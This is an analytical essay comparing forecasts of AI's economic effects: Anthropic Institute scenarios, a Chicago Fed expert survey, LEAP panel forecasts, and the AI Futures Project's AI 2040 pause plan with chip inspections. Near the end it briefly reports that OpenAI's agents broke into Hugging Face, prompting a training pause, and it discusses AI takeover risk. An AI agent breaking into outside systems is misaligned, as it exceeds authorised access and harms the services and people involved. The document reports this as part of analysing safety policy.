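Two details of the questionnaire make the match less impressive. The question about time savings asked about today's AI, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030, so the model probably understates the savings respondents expect by then. The capability figure, in contrast, may be too high. The researchers convert six tasks out of eight into 71% of cognitive work, but when they asked cognitive workers how much of their own working time AI could take over by 2030, the median answer was 27%. With that figure, AI would affect 0.27 × 0.62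 ≈ 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robots, new government policy, business cycles, financial crises, catastrophic risks and falls in consumer demand. Two of these omissions probably make the extreme scenario look better for workers than it should.

If nearly a fifth of cognitive workers lost their jobs, they would spend less, and the businesses they buy from would cut jobs too. The model can't produce this spiral because it assumes that people buy everything the economy makes. Higher pay for everyone else also depends on AI not doing physical work. Capable robots would compete with electricians, whose wages had just risen by a third. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

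Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can do essentially all work, including building more machines. In these models, growth accelerates dramatically and the labour share falls towards zero. Wages could rise or fall because, as above, they depend on output multiplied by the labour share, and output grows rapidly while the share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek think such an economy will probably arrive at some point, since rising wages eventually make even expensive robots worth building.

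Policy could change the results in either direction. Governments could retrain workers or support their incomes, but they could also face demands to block data centres or pause AI development, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which they say are meant for comparing the consequences of different assumptions, not for prediction. Peter McCrory, a co-author, also told Axios that people have some choice over which future comes about. These are fair reasons to leave out probabilities in a tool that lets users enter their own views. But readers may well assume that the middle scenario is the most likely, especially when a survey's results fall close to it. Some of the economists who reviewed the draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the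 modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

### Young workers in 2026

The clearest sign of change in the labour market so far is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

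Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has not adjusted. Graduate unemployment could therefore look fairly ordinary, because someone who can't get a first job in software may take a different job or stay at university.

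These findings fit the modest and substantial scenarios about equally well. In the model, about 0.6% of cognitive workers quit each month, or roughly 7% a year. Employers could therefore cut cognitive employment by 3.9% over three and a half years by not replacing people who leave, and beginners would feel the effect first. In the extreme scenario, most of the 21.5% cut comes in 2028 and 2029, when employment falls faster than people quit, so a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations would be a warning sign of that scenario.

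The model doesn't distinguish workers by age, so a large effect on the young may barely show in its totals. If people aged 22 to 25 held 5% of cognitive jobs (an invented figure), a 19% shortfall in their employment would reduce total cognitive employment by only about 1%.

AI may not be the cause of the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that blaming AI for the decline was a flawed diagnosis. Remote work is another possible explanation, because many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and employers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with data on remote work by occupation and still found the gap. Higher interest rates don't seem to explain it either, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

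Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap shrinks when they account for education. They also report that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive patterns and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

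The official labour share can't settle the question yet. Only changes in it can be compared with the model, which starts from a conventional value of 60%. Axios reports that the official share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, but a level below the substantial scenario's doesn't mean that it has fallen further than in that scenario. The share was also already shrinking before AI could have had much effect.

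### The first number that would tell the scenarios apart

Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, its spread and its productivity gains are growing. These inputs should separate before GDP or unemployment does, and a recession is less likely to disguise them. The growth curves in the paper imply the following shares of all work done with AI:

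| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

By mid-2027 the share in the extreme scenario is more than twice as high as in the modest one. The share is the product of capability and adoption, whose starting values come from separate sources. For adoption, the researchers started with the US Census Bureau's survey of firms and reduced the result to 10%, because firms that use AI don't use it for all their work. The size of that reduction is partly guesswork.

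"Observed exposure", the published figure behind capability, is therefore probably the first one to watch. It measures the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude. Averaged over all occupations, it was 14% at the start. In the paper's scenarios, it rises to about 16%, 18% or 24% by mid-2027, so the extreme scenario should stand out within a year.

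Observed exposure has weaknesses as a test. It measures what people do with AI, but the scenarios' values for 2030 come from ratings of what AI could do, so the curves begin with one quantity and end with another. It is also based only on the use of Claude, a product of the company that published the scenarios. If many customers moved to a competitor, observed exposure could fall while the use of AI was rising.

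## The odds experts give: forecasts attached to slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Anthropic Institute doesn't give probabilities for its three economic scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) wrote three others for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They asked several groups of people how likely each of these was, and what they expected to happen to the American economy, both overall and under each scenario.

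### Who answered, and what the scenarios describe

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

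Only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel Prize winners. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and continent changed the results little, but it couldn't correct for whatever made some economists willing to spend a working day on questions about AI.

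Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
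| Physical tasks | Unloads the dishwasher in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as people do, and drives taxis anywhere | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave respondents to judge how widely it is adopted. A capability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, therefore comes close to AGI as defined at the start. The forecasts for 2050 describe life two decades after that point. No scenario describes a standstill, so respondents had to include the probability of almost no progress under "slow".

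The average probabilities were similar across groups:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

### What they expect of the economy

Each cell in the next table shows the group's median forecast overall, followed by its median if progress is rapid. Growth rates are yearly averages over five years. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

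| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 3.0% / 4.5% |
| Growth in output per hour, to 2030 | 2.0% / 3.2% | 2.2% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.6% | 2.0% / 3.0% |
| Growth in output per hour, to 2050 | 2.5% / 4.0% | 3.1% / 5.0% | 2.1% / 3.5% | 2.2% / 4.0% |
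| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% / 59.3% | 61.3% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.2% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% / 55.0% | 59.7% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 58.0% |

The economists forecast modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario AI beats people at most tasks by 2030, but they expect the economy to grow more slowly in the late 2040s than it did from 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged about 4%. They also expect AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030, not far below the 30% of work in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which growth over the same five years averages nearly 8%.

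The economists' most common reason for expecting so little was slow and uneven adoption, and many cited electrification, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stuck too closely to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions.

The economists were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. For labor force participation in 2050, the typical economist gave a 10% chance of a rate below 45.5% and a 10% chance of a rate above 61%. At 45.5%, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

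Economists expect rapid progress to change the work people do more than how satisfied they are with their lives. Care and service jobs would employ 57% of the labour force in 2050, up from 46% in 2025, while skilled trades and industrial jobs would shrink from 13% to 8%. The median household would earn $100,000 a year after inflation, compared with about $93,000 in the overall forecast. Average life satisfaction would slip from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale.

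Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. They multiply the gap in labour force participation between the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid one (55.0%) by today's 270 million adults, which gives roughly 11 million people. Some of these people might stop working by choice. Some economists wrote that rapid progress could make people rich enough to prefer leisure, and someone who retires early on AI profits lowers participation as much as a clerk who gives up looking for work.

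### Whether the forecasts add up

A forecaster who gives a figure for each scenario has implicitly given an overall figure too. It should be the average of the scenario figures, weighted by their probabilities. For growth from 2025 to 2029, the economists' medians were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.47%

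Their overall forecast was 2.5%, which is consistent with their scenario forecasts. For superforecasters and the public, the difference between the two is also under 0.2 percentage points. The AI experts' answers are less consistent. Their scenario forecasts imply growth of 2.8% in 2025–29 and 3.7% in 2045–49, but their overall forecasts were 2.5% and 3.0%.

The AI experts may still be consistent, because the rule holds exactly only for averages and these are medians. Someone who sees an 80% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of 10% growth has an average forecast of 3.6% but a median of 2%. A quarter of the AI experts put growth in the late 2040s at 10% or more if progress is rapid, so their averages probably lie well above their medians.

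Some of the agreement also comes from the procedure, because Karger and colleagues pointed out inconsistencies and let people revise their answers. Even so, for a later calculation they had to drop 6 to 16% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, and up to 42% of the public's. In those cases, no forecast for the two slower scenarios could make the person's overall range consistent with their range for rapid progress. The curves that the researchers fitted to the answers may have caused some of these inconsistencies.

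The same arithmetic helps explain why the overall forecasts look ordinary. If economists doubled the odds of rapid progress to 28% and lowered the odds of slow progress by the same amount, expected growth would rise by only 0.14 × (3.3 − 2.0) ≈ 0.2 percentage points. If they kept the odds at 14% but expected 10% growth under rapid progress, it would rise by 0.14 × (10 − 3.3) ≈ 0.9 points.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

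Two people can expect different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will be, or because they disagree about what a given capability would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, who compared published forecasts in 2025, concluded that the dispute was mostly about AI. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of their total spread, into four parts:

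| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

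Most of the spread comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Of the disagreement about growth, 98% (16.1 parts in 16.4) concerns the economy. The AI experts' answers show the same pattern.

The method could have attributed more of the spread in growth forecasts to disagreement about AI than to disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters. One expects 8% growth if AI progress is rapid and gives rapid progress a 40% chance, while the other expects 6% and gives it a 10% chance. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. In this example, disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of the spread and disagreement about the economy for 3%. Among real economists, disagreement about AI accounts for so little of the spread because most of them think even rapid progress would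 change growth by only about a percentage point.

But 98% is surely too high, for two reasons. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only overall and for rapid progress, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI that just qualifies and another superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it is small, because most people whose written reasons departed from the scenario made the same change: they assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

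The third problem is that the scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who agree on everything up to then may still imagine very different AI in 2050. That could be why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the spread in participation forecasts for 2030 but 39.7% for 2050.

A rough check that keeps all three scenarios separate gives a less lopsided result. Using the economists' average odds, the overall growth forecast for 2025–29 is 2.0% if growth in every scenario is set at the lower quartile of the forecasts, and 2.9% if it is set at the upper quartile. Using the median growth forecasts, changing the odds from 60% slow and 7% rapid to 17% slow and 20% rapid, which are also quartiles, raises the overall forecast from 2.3% to 2.6%. Disagreement about the economy still matters about two and a half times as much as disagreement about the odds.

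### How such panels have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, has been collecting predictions about AI for long enough to check some of them. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%.

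With that many questions, a few events given odds of 2% should happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Later panels, however, erred in the same direction. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

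For example, the panel forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, but this time horizon had already reached 3.1 hours by May. If it doubled every four months, it would pass 3.4 hours within weeks and reach roughly 11 hours by the end of the year.

The panel's next forecast looks even more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, published in June 2026, in which the median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months at the recent pace and under ten months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. For the forecast to be right, each doubling would have to take about two and a half years or longer. Some panellists may have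 answered before the May result, and others may doubt that anyone will have reliable tests for such long tasks, but neither reason seems enough to explain a three-year gap.

LEAP also repeated part of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026. The median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the original survey. The panel has a different mix of experts and answered later on average, so it is hard to tell whether opinions changed. The economists on the panel expected growth of 3.0% under rapid progress, close to the original 3.3%. The computer scientists, a group missing from the original survey, expected 5.0%.

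When forecasters underestimate AI progress, that is a reason to raise the odds of the rapid scenario. But as the earlier arithmetic shows, raising those odds barely changes the economists' growth forecasts. The forecasts depend most on how the economy is assumed to respond to very capable AI, and no panel has a track record of predicting that response yet.

Answers from such panels also depend on exactly what panellists are asked to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but the institute first reported these shares as probabilities, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist certain that 20% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 80% "moderate" would give rapid progress no chance of winning the vote, but the report would have shown a 20% chance. The blogger titotal, who criticised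 the AI 2027 model, analysed the mistake in detail. The institute corrected its report.

### A median of 2050, on a condition

In the June survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

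It is easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the condition lowers them:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions.)

The definition also pushes the date back, because it is much stricter than the one used at the start. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could replace nearly every accountant, programmer and lawyer and still fail because the top tenth of diplomats were better at their jobs. Most of the panel would then have to agree that a system had passed, which could take further years of argument.

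Even with such a strict definition, the panel's forecasts are hard to reconcile. In February the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rapid scenario would best describe AI at the end of 2030. In June the panel gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. An expert could hold both views, since AI might fit the rapid scenario better than the moderate one before it could do the work of every profession. But in the rapid scenario, AI already outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and does years of research in months. Anyone who accepts both figures has to explain why AI that does research this fast would need most of another decade to master the remaining office jobs.

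## AI 2040, Plan A: a recommended future with predicted effects

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Four of the six authors also wrote *AI 2027*. They still expect an unchecked race to superintelligence to end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding permanent power, and "Plan A" is what they would like to happen instead. Even with the slowdown, output in the scenario roughly doubles every year in the mid-2030s. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect much slower growth, with American output rising by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even under rapid AI progress.

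The authors recommend the agreement but don't expect it. They do, however, offer the effects that follow it as predictions.

### The agreement

Kokotajlo summed up the plan in four principles on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He said governments should gain time by preventing runaway AI research, make companies publish all their AI research, spread AI widely, and keep the whole process reversible.

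The two governments don't trust each other, so each checks what the other is doing by tracking chips. Only a few companies design or make the most advanced chips, and most existing ones sit in data centres too large to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5% of the chips. Those chips go into licensed data centres that both sides monitor. Companies keep training new models there, below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, once AI has reached the level of the best human experts, the countries stop raising the ceiling, and these systems work on making superintelligence safe.

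Computing power keeps growing while the agreement holds, so if the agreement collapsed, companies could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. The countries therefore agree to destroy the newer data centres if that happens, which AI 2040 calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

### From 2029 to 2040

The dates below come from Rodriguez and Cox and Astral Codex Ten, except for the number of AI agents, which comes from Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*

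| Date | AI | Economy and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree not to race | |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise the capability ceiling | Growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33 |
| 2033 | 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed | Unemployment rises, and a "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person a year |
| 2035 | The pause at expert level begins around this time | The dividend reaches $1.6 million, and cancer has cures |
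| 2036–37 | The pause continues | About 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | Trusted AI systems take final control of such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | People still decide everyday policy |

Sixty million agents running at 20 times human speed do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people working around the clock. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the agents are equivalent to roughly 5 billion full-time workers, more than the world's labour force. Once AI reaches expert level, the number of agents doubles once or twice a year.

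That makes the collapse in employment easier to understand, but the collapse is still far outside what economists expect. The typical economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave only a 10% chance that fewer than 45.5% of adults would have a job or be looking for one in 2050, even after rapid AI progress. In AI 2040, that share falls to about 8% by 2037.

The dividend is hard to interpret. It grows 64-fold in two years because it is tied to the production of computing power. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would cost some $540 trillion a year, roughly 17 times what the country produces now. The economy in the story has probably doubled about three times by 2035, to only about eight times its present size. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario adjusts its dollar amounts for extreme deflation, so the figure may mostly reflect how cheap computing has become.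 Webull gives the dividend as $1 million per person, but the total would still exceed the output of an economy eight times as large as today's.

The date for curing cancer is ambitious even compared with Amodei's essay, in which he allowed 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Here the cures come at about the time AI reaches expert level, which leaves almost no time for human trials unless the successful drugs enter them well before 2035. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the date while arguing with people who want faster AI progress, and he stresses that his post is not an official account.

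Kokotajlo is more confident about material life than social life. By 2036 or 2037, robots have built new apartment buildings, and anyone who wants a nice home can have one. Almost everything is cheap. Several companies in several countries sell similar AI systems and must disclose how they trained them.

Most of the new factories stand in special economic zones that all the countries monitor, partly to prevent an arms race in economic growth. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years. The zones also keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

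Kokotajlo expects political factions to split and re-form around new disputes, and some ideologies to give way to others based on ideas that AI discovered. He expects social change to be much faster than today because people will constantly talk to machines that think a hundred times faster than they do, though it can't keep up with those machines.

### What doubling every year would take

*AI 2040* predicts that world output will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. The figure comes from the project's economic model and implies average growth of about 70% a year, since 1.7¹⁰ ≈ 200. Doubling every year would multiply output by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten years. In the scenario, growth starts lower, and the countries later cap it at one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of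 tradable rights to computing power.

Output can rise 32-fold without everything becoming 32 times as plentiful. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care from other people. If goods become 63 times as plentiful and the amount of care stays the same, output at the old prices becomes 0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 1 = 32 times as large. But goods would also become much cheaper, and if their price falls by a factor of 63, output measured at the new prices only about doubles. Statisticians update prices along the way and get an answer in between. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP growth is a weak guide to which of two possible technological futures is more prosperous.

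Physical production would still have to grow enormously. If American electricity use rose 32-fold along with output, the country would need more than four times what the world generates today.

How fast an economy can expand depends on how much machinery it needs and how much of its output it reinvests. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of machines and buildings, and people reinvest a share *s* of output, then, ignoring wear and tear:

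doubling time ≈ 0.69 × *k* / *s* years

In rich countries *k* is around three, so even an economy that reinvested all its output would need about two years to double. If *k* fell to one because machines ran day and night without staff, the economy could double every year by reinvesting 69% of its output, leaving 31% for people to consume. If they consumed half, doubling would take 1.4 years, so a generous dividend slows growth. Once the economy was 32 times as large, 31% of its output would be about ten times today's total output.

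Binder (2026), who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar growth rate from standard data on American industry in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series, uses the same kind of reasoning. If free robots and AI replaced every worker, growth would depend only on how quickly factories, mines and power plants could produce more of themselves. The series assumes present production methods. A revision in May 2026 made its figures for robots and computing more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

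These growth rates are for an economy that is already automated, and automating it also takes time. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what happens if investors put a share of GDP into factories that are run entirely by robots and reinvest everything they make. As an illustration, suppose the robot sector doubles every year through reinvestment and the rest of the economy adds 1% of GDP annually. The sector then needs almost eight years to match existing capital worth three years of GDP. Adding 5% a year instead saves only a little over two years. If the sector doubles only every two years, matching existing capital with 1% a year takes more than thirteen years. Growth as fast as in AI 2040 therefore seems to require large early investments in robots, when many investors will still doubt that the robots work.

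Present trends in robot production support widely different forecasts. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. It estimates that they also made 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. If both trends continued to 2033, companies would make a billion humanoids that year but just over a million arms. Epoch AI warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base. If humanoid production instead doubled every ten months, the rate Epoch AI found for four-legged robots, companies would make about 12 million humanoids in 2033.

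Many economists reject the predicted growth rates. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think growth of 4 to 5% is more reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* treats faster growth as a real possibility but predicts that weak links, the tasks that limit overall output, will slow it. For example, people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s had, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. AI 2040's scenario avoids this limit only if AI and robots take over practically every task. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which has no robots, growth reaches about 15%.

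### Judging predictions when nobody signs

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Their predictions for the 2030s assume the plan happens, so probably nobody will ever be able to check them. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with the plan, which leaves a 4 to 17% chance that the plan happens without a total catastrophe.

The forecast also depends on much more than an agreement. Astral Codex Ten explains that the exercise required America to make only good decisions while other countries behaved naturally. Suppose the countries sign in 2029 but most Americans are jobless and poor in 2037. The authors could fairly reply that Congress never passed the dividend, but a critic could also fairly object that a forecast with this many conditions rules out very little.

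A forecast for worlds with an agreement also does not isolate the effects of the agreement itself. For example, governments might sign only after a terrible accident that also made people accept strict controls on AI. If things then went well, the accident would be part of the reason, and an agreement signed without one might work less well.

Some of the predictions can still be tested without an agreement:

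| Prediction | Does it need the agreement? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in 2030 if nobody slows AI down | No | Whether it arrives by then |
| Very fast growth once AI and robots do most work | No | GDP and robot production |
| Inspectors can monitor nearly all advanced chips | Only in part | Trials of the equipment |
| People live well when 8% have jobs | Yes | Partial evidence from smaller job losses |
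| Safe superintelligence by 2040 | Yes | None before the event |

The growth prediction is the most useful of these because it can be tested even if there is no agreement. AI 2040 says output would grow even faster without the limits on AI and robots. If there is no agreement, AI and robots become as capable and numerous as the scenario depicts for 2033, and growth still stays near 5%, then its economic model is wrong. If growth stays low because AI itself stalls, its AI forecast is wrong instead. A grader therefore has to record AI capabilities and robot numbers as well as GDP.

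A wager reported in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) will give an early result. The bet is on whether real US GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a 20% chance. An economy like AI 2040's would easily pass that mark.

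Engineers could test the monitoring sooner. Astral Codex Ten puts the necessary technology one to two years away, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. A company could install it in one data centre and invite outsiders to try to cheat it. This test would not show whether inspectors could find hidden data centres.

### Scenario scrutiny

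The AI Futures Project wrote its proposal as a story because it believes in "scenario scrutiny", the idea that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible scenario in which it succeeds. The group thinks most AI policies fail this test because their success is hard to describe or comes with unpleasant side effects. It suspects people rarely write such scenarios because they might find problems with their own policy, and because writing one for a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain.

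Plan A shows how writing out a scenario in detail can reveal problems that someone who only wrote "negotiate a pause" would probably miss. If the United States slows down AI on its own, China may overtake it, so the plan needs an agreement. Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement needs inspections. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of the chips, and a country could use those for a secret military project, but the team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Treaties also tend to fail after a while, as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, did in 2026. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too modest for anyone to track. The pause therefore can't last fifty years, so Plan A pushes AI forward in the early 2030s instead of stopping it.

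But the people looking for obstacles also want the plan to succeed. The reader who admired the scenario's detail when commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement also noticed that it omits a branch in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks the government might do this if the companies are so dangerous and unpopular, and that it already has the legal power. Scenario scrutiny also can only show that a route to success exists, not how likely it is. Readers who have just followed the route in detail will tend to overrate its likelihood, as the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did. The authors' own estimate of 5 to 20% helps correct for this.

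### The agreement, the loss of work and the delay

Many readers will find the agreement unbelievable. The same commenter argued that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that accepting Plan A requires first accepting the AI safety community's view of both. Semafor reports that people who want faster progress reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, which removes their reason for a deal. AI 2040 answers that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it, and that China has the same reasons to fear losing control of AI.

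Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned operations together while Soviet spies were watching the Manhattan Project. This shows that countries can cooperate despite deep distrust, but those allies were fighting an enemy whose existence nobody disputed. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who build largely on American progress. This version seems more believable because its first step needs only one government.

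A future in which nine out of ten people have no job will seem bleak to many, whatever the dividend. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that material needs would be "more than met", and the interview summary calls the social upheaval bewildering and scary but possibly good, depending on policy. This addresses worries about money better than worries about purpose or power. People who live on a dividend can still vote, but they lose an employee's power to strike. To keep any small group from ignoring everyone else, the plan relies on public research and on many companies and countries having equally capable AI. The authors don't claim to know whether people would be happy.

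Delay also causes deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if the agreement postponed cures by two years, some 20 million people, or about 0.25% of humanity, would die waiting. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If superintelligence could have prevented nearly all deaths from 2030, the risk would have to fall by more than seven points, because about 60 million people die each year and 600 million would die by 2040.

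Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so a fall to 15% would be several times the reduction needed to justify even the ten-year delay. Someone who puts the present risk at 2% should reject the ten-year delay but might accept the two-year one. Alexander replies to impatient readers that the alternative to cures in 2035 is AI running out of control in 2033, but this only persuades people who already think the risk is high.

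### Events since July 2026

Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Within days, according to the Associated Press, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Talks like these could lead to an agreement, but they fall far short of letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

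Developers have also paused some training without a treaty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company halted part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, which the Associated Press reported would end only once the company was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

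These pauses are some evidence against the authors' view that whoever leads the race won't slow down alone to reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the companies paused after specific failures and decided for themselves when to resume, whereas Plan A requires limits that last for years and that rivals can verify. The American government can also act quickly. Binder mentions that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government temporarily put export controls on it.

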